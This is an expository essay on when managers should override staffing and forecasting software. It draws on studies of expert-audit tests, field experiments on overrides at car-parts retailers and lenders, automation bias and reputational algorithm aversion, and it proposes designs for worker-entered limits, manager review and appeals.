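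Dina's 8% and Ed's 40% could describe managers who judge workers by how they look. What workers say about themselves may be stronger evidence. If 40% of vulnerable workers told their manager, and 1% of the others said something similar, the probability of harm for someone who had spoken up would be about 55%. Ana's statement therefore deserves more weight than a supervisor's impression that somebody looks worn out.

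### Knowledge that changes no decision

Ed's concern is informative, since it raises the probability from 3% to 4.4%. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) distinguishes such knowledge from knowledge that would change an action. It defines *boundary regret* as the loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing from the human. Boundary regret is zero for Ed because assigning the shift is still the better choice. For Dina it is 553 each time she voices concern, which she does for about 9.6% of workers, so consulting her is worth about 53 per worker. The paper proves that the value of consulting a person always equals the average boundary regret.

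They also tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, pairing an image classifier with each of five radiologists on five conditions. Adding the radiologist's reading improved the predictions on average. When they weighted false alarms five times as heavily as missed disease, only 7 of the 25 pairings contained any case in which the reading would have changed the action. Among the tenth of cases in which model and radiologist disagreed most, an average of 97% had no estimated boundary regret. These figures are estimates from a fitted model, but the arithmetic applies generally. An employer with little time for human review should use it on assignments near the threshold, which may not be the ones where the manager knows most.

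The threshold falls as the cost of harm rises. If harm cost 5,000 instead of 4,000, the threshold would be 4%, and Ed's concern would be enough to stop the shift. At 8,000 it would be 2.5%, below the 3% risk in the whole group, so the software alone should assign the shift to nobody. Dina's silence about a worker should then change the recommendation. Only about 1.3% of the workers she is not concerned about are vulnerable, so the rule would allow offering them the shift.

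### Swapping instead of leaving a gap

The benefit *B* depends on what happens if the worker doesn't take the shift. The figure of 200 assumes nobody else would take it. On the earlier three-person roster, however, replacing Ana on nights cost the employer only 30 more, because Cai could work instead.

Cai may be vulnerable too, so the manager has to compare two risks. If the harm is set at 4,000, the swap is worthwhile when Ana's risk exceeds Cai's by more than 30/4,000, or 0.75 percentage points. Even Ed's judgement can meet this threshold, because if he is concerned about Ana and not about Cai, her risk is 4.4% and Cai's is about 2.0%, a difference of 2.4 points. Evidence can therefore justify giving a shift to someone else even when it is too weak to justify leaving the shift empty. But Ed is concerned about so many people that he would soon run out of colleagues to swap them with.

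### Who sets the cost of harm

The employer receives most of the benefit of an extra shift, while the worker bears much of the harm. Suppose the employer bears 1,000 of the 4,000, as sick pay and the cost of cover, and the worker bears the rest as lost health and income. An employer that counted only its own costs would set the threshold at 200/1,000, or 20%. Dina's 19% would then fall just short, and the shift would go ahead only because the calculation left out the worker's losses.

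The figure for harm should therefore include what the worker loses, and workers should have some say in how large it is. It would also be better to set the figure in advance than to leave it to a supervisor who has an empty shift to fill at six in the evening. But withholding a shift for Ana's own good also costs her the pay, so a worker can have interests on both sides of the decision.

As with Ana's night shifts, the manager often doesn't need to put an exact price on a relapse into depression. At a 19% risk, withholding the shift is right whenever the harm is worth more than about 1,060 (200 divided by 0.188). The manager only has to judge whether a relapse is worse than losing 1,060, which most people would find easy. At Ed's 4.4% risk, the threshold is about 4,500, and reasonable people could disagree.

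Some harms are so grave that a company should not trade them against output at all. If night work could put somebody's life at risk, a ban is right, as it was for Ana. But a company can't ban every risk, because any shift carries some small chance of harming someone. An employer that won't say how much output it would give up to reduce a risk still makes that decision when it assigns shifts, only less openly.

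### Testing whether managers know more than the data

Dina's and Ed's percentages are invented. An employer would want to know whether its real managers have useful information that the records lack. Comparing their accuracy with the software's can't settle this, because a manager who has such information may still predict badly overall, for example by noticing exhaustion that the software misses but giving far too much weight to last week's argument.

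Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that avoids the problem by comparing an expert's judgements on cases that look the same in the data. If two patients have identical records and a doctor can tell which one is in danger, the doctor must be using something outside those records. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
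2. Count the expert's errors in the real data.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the expert's two judgements. Repeat this for the whole set many times, and count the errors in every shuffled copy.
4. Work out how often a shuffled copy does as well as the real data. If it rarely does, the expert probably has outside information.

An expert who used only the recorded data, plus some random inconsistency, would treat paired cases alike on average, so swapping would make no systematic difference. In symbols, the test looks for evidence against

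$$Y\perp \hat{Y}\mid X$$

where *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* the expert's judgement and *X* the recorded data. The statement means that once *X* is known, the judgement carries no further information about the outcome. Rejecting it implies that no algorithm using only *X*, however sophisticated, could capture everything the expert contributes.

The main theoretical result limits how often the test detects expertise that isn't there:

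$$P(\text{false detection})\le \alpha+\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{L}\right)+\frac{1}{K+1}$$

Here α is the error rate the tester chooses, *L* is now the number of pairs, *K* is the number of shuffled copies, and ε measures the worst mismatch within a pair. If every pair is identical, ε is zero, and a chosen rate of 5% with 1,000 copies becomes about 5.1%. Mismatches weaken the guarantee quickly, and with 1,000 pairs and an ε of 0.001, the middle term is 63%.

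#### The emergency room data

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The physicians' judgement was their decision whether to admit the patient. The bad outcomes were urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

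The physicians looked poor on accuracy alone, with 55% of their decisions correct. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had a bad outcome. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time, but it would have admitted only 73% of those who had a bad outcome, compared with 99% for the physicians. A cut-off of 1 would have admitted 98% of the patients who had a bad outcome and been correct 60% of the time, which is arguably better overall than the physicians' results.

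The physicians knew something the score did not include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, there were 44 in which the physicians treated the two patients differently and the outcomes also differed. The physicians picked the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs. This would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. One possible explanation is that physicians can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

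The result shows that physicians' judgement adds information, but it doesn't show which patients most need that judgement. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups with identical data, most with only a handful of people. If so many small groups were tested, physicians would appear to have expertise in some of them by chance.

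A broader version of the method groups cases that a whole class of algorithms can't usefully tell apart, even if the cases' data differ. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied it to 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms that look for a collapsed lung. Radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But on the 148 images where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients, while missing some of the sick ones. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage on these images came from reading the same data better. This version of the test can therefore detect skill as well as outside information, and a better algorithm might remove an advantage that comes from skill.

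### What a staffing version would need

An employer would need pairs of workers whose records matched on everything the scheduler uses, such as recent hours, night shifts and absences. Managers would have to record, ideally before seeing the software's recommendation, whether they were concerned about each worker, including those they left on the roster. The employer would also need to know which workers were actually vulnerable.

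The test would need many people because, if 3% of workers were vulnerable, only about 58 of 1,000 matched pairs would include exactly one vulnerable worker. Dina would single out the right worker in about 32 of these pairs and the wrong one in about 2, and would show no preference in the rest. Ed would single out the right worker in about 21 and the wrong one in about 9. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided only about one time in fifty, so the test would probably indicate that Ed has outside information too. His concern should not stop the shift, so an employer would still have to apply the threshold after the test.

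Health outcomes are the hardest to measure. The hospitals recorded deaths and readmissions, but an employer has no record of employees' sleepless nights or worsening depression. It does record sickness absences, but a worker who comes in exhausted counts as healthy in that data. A test based on absences could therefore miss a manager's ability to notice hidden exhaustion.

A good manager also changes the outcome by acting on concerns. If Dina worries about Ana and takes her off nights, and Ana stays well, the concern will look unfounded in the data. A manager who prevented every case of harm would seem to have been wrong each time. The emergency room study largely avoided this problem because a specialist usually decided on urgent treatment, rather than the physician who admitted the patient. The researchers could also see whether patients sent home came back.

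*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, who both predict how students will do and intervene to help them. It checks whether advisers' actions are related to students' later results in ways that administrative data cannot explain. Such a link is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers use outside information to target their help. In staffing, a shift change that helped everyone equally could produce a similar link even if the manager chose people at random.

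Ignoring managers' concerns on randomly chosen nights would separate prediction from effect, but it would mean sending people to shifts that their manager believed would harm them. Measuring workers' condition before the shift would be safer. Independent researchers could ask workers confidentially how exhausted they were on the day the manager recorded a judgement, then check whether the manager could identify the more exhausted person in each matched pair. The roster could not have affected the answers because it would not yet have taken effect. The researchers would still need separate evidence on how much a night shift harms someone that exhausted. They would also have to keep individual answers from the employer, or workers like Ana might not answer honestly.

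## What happens when managers override the software

A manager who knows something important about an employee can still make the schedule worse by acting on it badly. Ana's manager might rightly take her off nights, then give the shift to someone who has already worked six in a row. To learn whether overrides help, researchers need to compare outcomes when managers' changes stand and when they don't. Much of the best evidence of this kind concerns stock and hiring rather than rosters.

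### Store managers who change labour schedules

The research closest to staffing is *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* by Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022). *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* cites the 2026 version under its new title, *Human-algorithm interactions in labor scheduling decisions*. The paper is also the first chapter of Kwon's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, which describes its subject as how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. This implies that some overrides help, but not necessarily that overrides help on average.

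Labour productivity usually means output per hour worked, such as sales per hour. A manager who sends home two people the software scheduled for a slow afternoon raises productivity if sales don't fall. The store gains from that override, but the two people lose pay.

The dissertation's other chapters describe the same conflict. The second discusses flexible scheduling as a possible key driver of store productivity. The third studies how inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often, and Kwon argues that such schedules may help managers match staff to demand while harming employees' well-being and performance. A late change to the roster could therefore raise productivity in the short term but lead to more absences later.

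Managers choose when to override the software, so a researcher using store records to measure the effect of overrides needs something that changes how often managers override without otherwise affecting trade. One example is a new rule that head office introduces in some stores before others. A randomised experiment is a simpler way to measure the effect.

### Two experiments with car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports such an experiment at a US retailer of replacement car parts, where corporate buyers choose the stock for stores across the country. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the retailer had built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store, using local car registrations, the weather and the product's history.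 The tool flagged underperforming products for removal, but the buyers kept more than half of them.

The retailer wanted to know whether the buyers overrode the tool out of pride or because they had information the tool lacked. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

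But the overrides raised profit by more than 23% on growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the stock.

The average effect of overrides can differ greatly from their effect on particular parts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose growth-stage parts would have earned 10% of the profit if the tool had made every decision. If overrides raised profit on those parts by 23% but cut total profit by 5.77%, they must have cut profit on everything else by about 9%. Following the buyers only on growth-stage parts would then have raised total profit by 2.3% compared with using the tool alone.

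Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that new parts have no sales history for the tool to use, while buyers can ask other people about demand. Car dealerships handle most replacements during a car's warranty period and buy their parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see demand for a new part before an outside retailer does. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers constantly share this kind of information. The explanation fits the results well, although the experiment did not vary how much contact buyers had with suppliers.

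A later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) seems at first to contradict this one. It took place at a US car-parts chain, possibly the same retailer, since George Mason University mentions plans for further experiments there. This time people could adjust the forecast inputs to the inventory algorithm, and profit rose by 4.92% on average, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal Management Science.

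| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What people could change | The tool's decision to remove a product | The forecast inputs to the inventory algorithm |
| Average effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where their judgement helped most | Products new to the market | Products with high margins, little sales history or a large supplier |

In both experiments, people helped where there was little data, so the results are easier to reconcile than they seem from the averages. The larger benefit for products from large suppliers would also make sense if buyers learn most from their supplier contacts.

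People also intervened at different points. In 2020 the buyer's decision replaced the tool's, whereas in 2025 a person changed a number and the algorithm then used it to make the decision. Similarly, Ana's manager can bar her from night shifts and let the software rebuild the roster.

Separate evidence supports asking people only for what they can add. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking them only for an adjustment based on information the algorithm lacks. Suppose the sales data points to 100 customers and the manager knows that a festival will bring 20 more. A manager asked for a complete forecast might misread the sales data as pointing to 90 and answer 110. A manager asked only about the festival would answer 20, which, added to the 100, gives 120.

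The paper proves that asking for the adjustment works better because people make random errors, and its experiments with students and online workers support this. The advantage grows as people become less consistent in reading the data the algorithm already has, and shrinks as they become less consistent in using their own information. A perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well with either request.

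Still, the car-parts experiments do not isolate the effect of adjusting inputs, because the type of decision also differed between them. The 2020 tool proposed removals, so overriding it always meant keeping a product, and buyers who disliked dropping products would have repeated the same mistake. Someone deciding how much stock to hold can choose too much or too little. The tendency to keep products resembles the complaint that Amazon's warehouse managers hold on to spare staff, and BGR describes those managers looking for loopholes to add hours.

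The staffing equivalent of a new product is an employee whose record gives little information about their present condition, such as someone who started last week or someone with five good years whose father has just died. If the car-parts results carry over, managers' overrides should help most with these employees and least with those who have a long, steady record and no recent change in circumstances.

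### Hiring, lending and grocery orders

The hiring managers whom Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied also had extra information, but those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An interview probably predicts how long someone will stay much less well than a supplier's sales predict demand for a new part.

Supervising staff does not by itself give managers good information about them. NBER's *Organizational Approaches to Increased Worker Wellbeing and Productivity* reports research on managers who could reassign tasks when a shock affected some workers more than others. Their potential gains depended on how well they understood which workers were resilient to the shock, and many paid too little attention to make the most useful changes.

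Overrides worked better in lending. Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. They tested four arrangements, varying how much information the decision required and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's reasoning. In all four, the combination did better than either alone, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. Evaluators had to disagree with the algorithm sometimes, since one who accepts every recommendation adds nothing. The gains were larger when evaluators looked for contradictions in the algorithm's output and overrode it because of them.

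An evaluator can point to a contradiction, such as a roster recommendation that treats Ana as fully rested the day after the software recorded her double shift. But the recommendation that puts her on nights contradicts nothing in the records, so this method would not catch it.

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* shows that overrides can also cause shortages. Managers can order less than the software proposes, and some do so because recent sales were low. But sales cannot exceed the stock on the shelf. If a shop has 10 loaves and 18 people want one, the till records 10 sales. A manager who treats 10 as the demand and cuts the next order causes another shortage, and the low sales then seem to confirm the decision. The paper's analysis indicates that blocking the reductions most prone to this error would cut shortages with a reasonable increase in stock.

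Sales data can also understate the need for labour. Two cashiers who can each serve 30 customers an hour will never record more than 60 sales an hour, however many people leave the queue. A manager who sees 60 sales and rejects the software's recommendation for a third cashier has misread the data. A company could block that override, or at least question it, without blocking changes that protect a particular employee.

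### Splitting the difference

When people do have outside information, they often use too little of it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested the idea that people combine their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions:

$$f=w\,h+(1-w)\,a$$

Here *h* is the person's forecast, *a* is the algorithm's and *f* is the final answer. The weight *w* stays the same whether or not the person knows anything special. The researchers call this *naïve advice weighting*.

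Suppose a manager always splits the difference between the software's forecast and their own. For each of two Saturdays, the software forecasts 100 customers and the manager forecasts 140, so the final forecast is 120. On the first Saturday, the manager knows about a festival, and 140 customers come. On the second, the manager is just optimistic, and 100 come. The final forecast is wrong by 20 on both days. The manager should have deferred to the software less on the first Saturday, when there was a good reason to disagree, and more on the second.

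A better fixed weight does not solve this. If the manager has real information on one Saturday in ten, the weight that minimises the average squared error is one tenth, which gives a forecast of 104. This is clearly better on ordinary Saturdays, but on the day of the festival the forecast is wrong by 36 instead of 20. Telling managers to trust the software more can therefore improve their average accuracy while making their forecasts worse when they have real information.

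Managers can easily compromise on workloads in this way. If the software gives a grieving employee 100 items an hour and her supervisor thinks she can manage at most 60, a target of 80 may seem fair to everyone else but still be too much for her. Shift patterns are harder to split, but a manager might cut Ana's nights from four to two, which could still disrupt her sleep.

In the first of the three experiments, which was online, participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

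In the second experiment, prediction error fell by 25% when the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used, even though they did not explain how it worked. Knowing the inputs helps people tell whether the algorithm already has their information. If a supervisor learns that the software already counts last week's absences, the absences are no reason to reduce the worker's load again. If the inputs don't include bereavement, the supervisor has a reason to make the full adjustment for it instead of half.

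In the third experiment, participants were encouraged to stop averaging altogether and to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information. Error fell by 34%.

These effects are large for such simple instructions. But forecasting product demand is more clear-cut than judging a colleague's health, and a supervisor may be unsure whether what they have noticed counts as information. A list of inputs would help Ana's manager more than it would help someone who has only seen Ana looking tired.

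Warnings might help with unusual cases. *Warnings and Endorsements* examines how people work with AI when a case falls outside the range of its training data. Giving people both warnings and endorsements brought their answers 49% closer to the best possible prediction, and the benefit remained for cases only slightly outside the range.

But such a warning depends on recorded features. A 70-hour week would stand out in the data, but Ana's record looks ordinary, so the software would not warn anyone about her. An endorsement could even do harm by reassuring her manager about a recommendation that is sound for everyone else with the same record but not for her.

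### Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept software's output without checking it adequately. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that better AI can make this problem worse. Companies want staff to use AI recommendations but stay alert enough to overrule bad ones, and people have less reason to stay alert as the AI improves.

Suppose it takes two minutes to check a staffing recommendation properly. If one in ten recommendations is wrong, a manager finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If one in 500 is wrong, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours. At that rate, it is reasonable for a busy manager to stop checking, unless the remaining errors are very harmful.

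Better forecasting removes errors about customers and parcels, but not errors about how well an employee like Ana has slept. As the software improves, a growing share of its remaining errors comes from lacking facts that only a supervisor knows, yet the supervisor has less reason to check its recommendations.

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) proposes that people follow algorithms because of social pressure as well as confidence in the software. This pressure comes from the standing an algorithm has in a workplace. The paper's four studies used a set-up based on research into conformity, the tendency to go along with a group even when its answer looks wrong.

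If they are right, showing managers the software's inputs would solve only part of the problem. A manager could see that a recommendation doesn't account for an employee's bereavement and still follow it because the company seems to expect it.

Other research finds that people are too quick to reject software. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers make larger adjustments after a poor forecast from an AI system than after an equally poor one from a conventional model. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when it conflicted with their own experience of a location or with what other drivers were doing.

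Managers also override software partly because they are overconfident. Dargnies and colleagues (2024) ran an online hiring experiment with 744 workers and 754 managers. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that when managers received feedback on how well they had chosen, the share of decisions they handed to the algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. Such feedback is harder to give to a supervisor who overrides the software to protect an employee's health, because nobody sees how the employee would have coped with the shift.

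The same manager can trust the software too much and later trust it too little. For example, a manager might accept 40 recommendations without reading them and then, after one embarrassing error, spend the rest of the week rejecting good ones. A company that looked only at the average override rate would not notice either mistake.

### Overriding to look competent

Managers may also override software because agreeing with it makes them look unnecessary. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that this can happen even if everyone is perfectly rational.

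In the model, a worker sees an algorithm's prediction and then predicts which of two outcomes will occur. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and unskilled workers are less accurate. Workers know whether they are skilled, but their boss does not. The worker wants to seem skilled to the boss, who compares the worker's prediction with the algorithm's and with what happened.

The company would do best if unskilled workers always followed the algorithm and skilled workers always used their own judgement. But then disagreeing with the algorithm would prove a worker's skill, so unskilled workers would start disagreeing too, to look skilled. In the model, unskilled workers end up overriding the algorithm some of the time, even though they know its answer is more likely to be right.

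Invented numbers show what this does to a company. Suppose half of the workers are skilled and right 90% of the time, the rest are right 60% of the time, and the algorithm is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the workers' own. Solving the model gives these results:

| | Skilled workers | Unskilled workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they override the algorithm | 26% | 24% |
| Overrides that turn out to be right | 69% | 27% |

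Overall, staff and the algorithm together are right about 79.5% of the time, slightly less often than the algorithm alone would be (80%), even though half of the staff are better than the algorithm. The ideal arrangement would be right 85% of the time.

The two groups override almost equally often, so counting overrides would hardly help the boss tell the groups apart, but looking at the results would. This is another weakness in judging a staffing system by the number of manual changes, as Amazon's planners proposed to do.

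Weitzner also finds that unskilled workers override the algorithm more when it is less accurate. A wrong override then does them less harm, and skilled workers disagree with the algorithm more often, so disagreeing becomes a better way to look skilled.

The model is a theory, and Weitzner acknowledges that psychological explanations may also be partly right. The paper cites some evidence consistent with the model. In one experiment, patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. In research on bail decisions, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, although some of them may simply have been mistaken.

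Two of the model's assumptions fit staffing poorly. The model assumes that the boss eventually learns the right answer, but a boss seldom learns whether a night shift would have made someone ill. A bluff about an employee's health is therefore less likely to be found out than a bluff about tomorrow's sales. The model also assumes that overriding can make a manager look good. In a company that counts overrides as failures, a worried manager has the opposite incentive and may send an exhausted employee to the busy station to avoid recording another override.

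### Favouritism and other motives

Managers can also use overrides to favour some employees over others. If a manager can take Ana off nights without giving a reason, another manager can give the best shifts to a friend and the worst to someone who complained, and the roster won't show the difference. Favouritism is possible even when the reason for an override is true, because a manager may accept one employee's account of a bad month and dismiss another's.

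The hiring study could not separate favours from honest mistakes, because people hired as a favour and people hired on a poor hunch may both leave early. In the car-parts trade, a friendly contact who tells a buyer about early sales of a new part also wants the buyer to stock it. Overrides on new products still helped, so the information was useful on average, but some buyers may still have been biased.

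In staffing, the people affected are easier to identify. If a manager changes 20 night shifts in three months and the same two employees pick up 15 of them, somebody should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as the two employees wanting the night premium. The pattern alone proves nothing, but it is more informative than the total number of overrides.

Overriding the software for reasons other than profit is not always suspect. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed its staff. The bakers deliberately overruled the software, using what they could sense on the spot, which the software did not consider. They also acted on motives that were central to their craft but made no sense in terms of efficiency.

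A study that scored those bakers on waste or sales alone would count some of their choices as errors, even though they were never trying to minimise waste. The company might still want them to, but better forecasts won't settle that disagreement about goals.

Managers who change rosters often have goals that the software leaves out. Most employers adjust computer-made schedules by hand to keep employees happy, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Complaints about scheduling are a common reason people quit, but standard staffing models don't include the cost of replacing them. A manager who pays for an extra hour of overtime to spare someone a miserable week may be saving the company that cost.

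Adding the missing costs to the software's objective would make some overrides unnecessary. The article describes University of North Carolina research on staffing operating rooms, where a model that captured the hidden costs usually left to human schedulers could reduce staffing costs significantly. Such a model could learn that a shift pattern is generally unpopular, but it still would not include the reason one person cannot work it this month.

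### What profit and accuracy leave out

The main results above concern profit, prediction error, labour productivity and how long new employees stay. A worker's health can affect some of these, but the researchers did not set out to measure it. An override that protects a worker will therefore often look like a mistake on these measures.

On the three-person roster, keeping Ana off nights raised the cost from 300 to 330. A study that measured only the cost of the schedule would record her manager's decision as a 10% loss. If ten managers each made one such change and each prevented a relapse, the study would calculate the added cost correctly but omit the prevented relapses. It would conclude that managers' discretion was expensive and that the company should limit it.

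Evidence that overrides improve a store's results would not show that they are good for its staff. A manager who cancels shifts whenever trade is slow may raise sales per hour, and a study of productivity would count those overrides as successes. But the workers who lost the hours could be worse off. In the survey by Schneider and Harknett, workers with recently cancelled shifts reported more distress.

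Among these studies, the third chapter of Kwon's dissertation comes closest to measuring workers' health, through lateness and absence. These measures are useful because employers already record them for every shift and they can reflect tiredness or illness, but they can also reflect a broken-down bus or a second job. The chapter is about inconsistent schedules, whatever their source, so it does not show whether employees do better when a manager overrides the software.

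Some of these findings probably still apply to health. People who average their own judgment with advice in fixed proportions when forecasting sales may well do the same when judging how much work a grieving colleague can take, since the habit concerns how they treat advice. Managers should be at least as tempted to stop checking good software with rosters as with job applicants. But the sizes of the effects do not carry over. A 5.77% fall in the profit on car parts cannot be used to estimate how many harmful shifts managers prevent, or how many they cause by moving the burden to someone like Cai.

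These results also do not show that enforcement is safe for employees. A company would learn more from a version of the car-parts experiment that recorded whether each override concerned demand or a particular employee, without recording the employee's reason, and that asked employees confidentially about their health. If overrides about demand lowered profit, that would suggest bad judgement, but profit lost through overrides about an employee could be the cost of protecting that person. The company could then compare that cost with any improvement in health.

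## Designing human review of staffing decisions

A manager who must approve every staffing recommendation may still assign an employee to a night shift she can't work if the manager has only 30 seconds to decide or expects trouble for refusing. Review works better if it starts with workers stating what they can and cannot do, before the software calculates anything. Workers should also be able to appeal the manager's decision to someone else.

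### What workers enter

For *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), Lee, Nigam and colleagues built a web tool in which shift workers describe the schedules they want. A worker first picks the features that matter to them, such as total weekly hours, weekday-only work or the same days every week. The worker then chooses the better option from each of a series of pairs, and the software estimates how much weight they give each feature. Finally, the worker checks whether the estimate looks right. The researchers interviewed 25 shift workers who tried the tool and asked three managers how they would use the results.

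Suppose Ana prefers 32 hours with no nights to 36 hours with one night, but would rather work 40 hours with one night than 32 with none. Avoiding a night is then worth more than four hours' pay to her but less than eight. This range is useful if she merely dislikes nights. If nights make her ill, the software could still give her a night shift plus eight extra hours and count her as better off. Scheduling forms should therefore have separate questions about what workers want and what they cannot do.

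The workers' preferences varied widely, and comparing pairs helped them discover what they wanted. Some said their employers did not track or use their preferences, and some wanted a person to stay involved in scheduling decisions. The managers thought the tool could help them make schedules that workers liked, but disagreed about what made a schedule fair. Interviews with 25 people show that workers can express preferences this way, but not that the resulting schedules improve anyone's health.

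Lee and colleagues also asked workers how managers should decide who gets which shifts. The options included seniority, having volunteered for unpopular shifts, reliability (turning up on time and rarely cancelling), and having received fewer hours because of circumstances such as healthcare or childcare. An employer that rewarded reliability and ignored those circumstances would penalise sick workers much as Deliveroo did, even if most of its workers had voted for the rule.

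*Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness* (2019) proposes collecting more personal information. Its scheduler uses each worker's backlog, past productivity and current mood to recommend when to work and when to rest. It uses mood to predict how much the worker will soon get done, on the theory that happier workers are more productive. The aim is good, since workers tire over long sessions and need breaks. But an employer can keep Ana off nights without a running record of her mood, and she might well report a better mood than she feels if her shifts depended on it.

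### Storing a limit without a diagnosis

Suppose that in January Ana asks to come off nights until 1 March. The scheduler needs her name, the shifts the limit covers and the date it ends. In the notation of the basic scheduling formula, the entry is

$$a_{\text{Ana},\,\text{night},\,t}=0\quad\text{for every date } t \text{ before 1 March}$$

Nothing in that line mentions depression. The same entry would suit a worker with epilepsy, a new baby or an evening course.

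If an employer lets workers block shifts only for health reasons, anyone who sees a block knows that the worker has a health problem. Letting every worker block some shifts without giving a reason makes this harder to infer. For example, if 10 of 100 workers block shifts for health reasons and 50 others do so for other reasons, only 10 of the 60 workers with a block have a health reason. A two-month block on night shifts would still stand out more than a single blocked Saturday, so the employer should also restrict who can see the blocks.

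If workers can block shifts without giving a reason, some will do so for leisure, which makes scheduling harder for the employer. A monthly allowance would limit this. A longer restriction could require confirmation from an occupational health adviser, who would tell the scheduler only that the restriction applies.

A week before the limit ends on 1 March, the software should remind Ana rather than her manager, since she knows how she is sleeping. If she does not reply, letting the limit lapse could put her on nights when she is too unwell to answer messages, while extending it indefinitely could cost her the night premium. A two-week extension with a second reminder is a reasonable compromise, because losing two weeks of premium is easier to recover from than a relapse.

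Sometimes no schedule will satisfy every limit. If everyone else is away on 14 February, the software should report that it cannot fill the night shift, not assign Ana without telling the manager. The manager can then weigh the drawbacks of paying a colleague overtime, calling an agency or running the shift one person short, and decide what to do.

### The manager's decision and the worker's appeal

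When the roster is ready, the manager should see the inputs behind each proposal to help them judge how much weight to give a fact the software lacks. The screen should also show the cost of the best alternative. The manager can then accept the proposal, change it for one date, or add a limit and have the software rebuild the roster.

The employer also has to choose what happens if the manager does not respond. When software proposes moving people during a shift, an unanswered proposal should leave everyone where they are. If managers then have too little time for review, the company loses some output, and managers will easily get senior staff to notice the problem. If unanswered proposals take effect automatically, the workers bear the consequences of rushed review instead.

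Ana also needs a way to appeal if her manager refuses. A sick Deliveroo rider had nowhere to send a doctor's note, and nobody at Amazon answered Cavagnaro's last email. The person who hears the appeal should not be the manager who made the decision or anyone who reports to that manager, and must be able to change the roster before the shift starts. One solution to late answers is to suspend the disputed assignment until somebody responds.

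Workers could abuse that rule by appealing against every Saturday night shift. The employer could limit automatic suspensions to a few a year and handle further appeals in the normal way. The appeal form should ask which shift the worker cannot do and what they could do instead. It should not ask why, because Ana might then have to tell a stranger what she had told only her manager.

### Which decisions a manager should see

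An employer has to decide which recommendations go to a manager and in what form. Researchers have tested several designs, mostly outside staffing:

| Design | What the manager does | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Accepts or rejects every recommendation | Many kinds of assisted decision |
| Flagged review | Looks only at cases that meet a rule | Personal finance apps |
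| Selective advice | Decides some cases without a recommendation | An online hiring game |
| Corrected forecast | Supplies an estimate that software converts into a decision | Stock-ordering experiments |
| Menu | Chooses among several good schedules | School start times |

#### Full approval and the limit of attention

The software in Amazon's pilot makes a round of recommendations every three minutes, or 160 rounds in an eight-hour shift. A manager who takes 30 seconds to review each round spends 80 minutes on this, a sixth of the shift.

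Even this is optimistic, because a round may propose several moves. If each round moved four people and each move took 30 seconds to check, review would take two minutes per round, or five hours and 20 minutes in total. That would leave one minute in every three for everything else, including talking to the people on the shift. The manager learns things from those conversations that the software's data leaves out, so heavy review can take up the time needed to gain the knowledge that makes review worthwhile.

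A weekly roster is much easier to check. In 2021 Amazon's BFI4 warehouse had 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, or about 32 workers per manager. If 32 people each work five shifts, a week's roster also contains 160 assignments. At 30 seconds each, checking them takes the same 80 minutes, but the manager does it once a week instead of once a shift.

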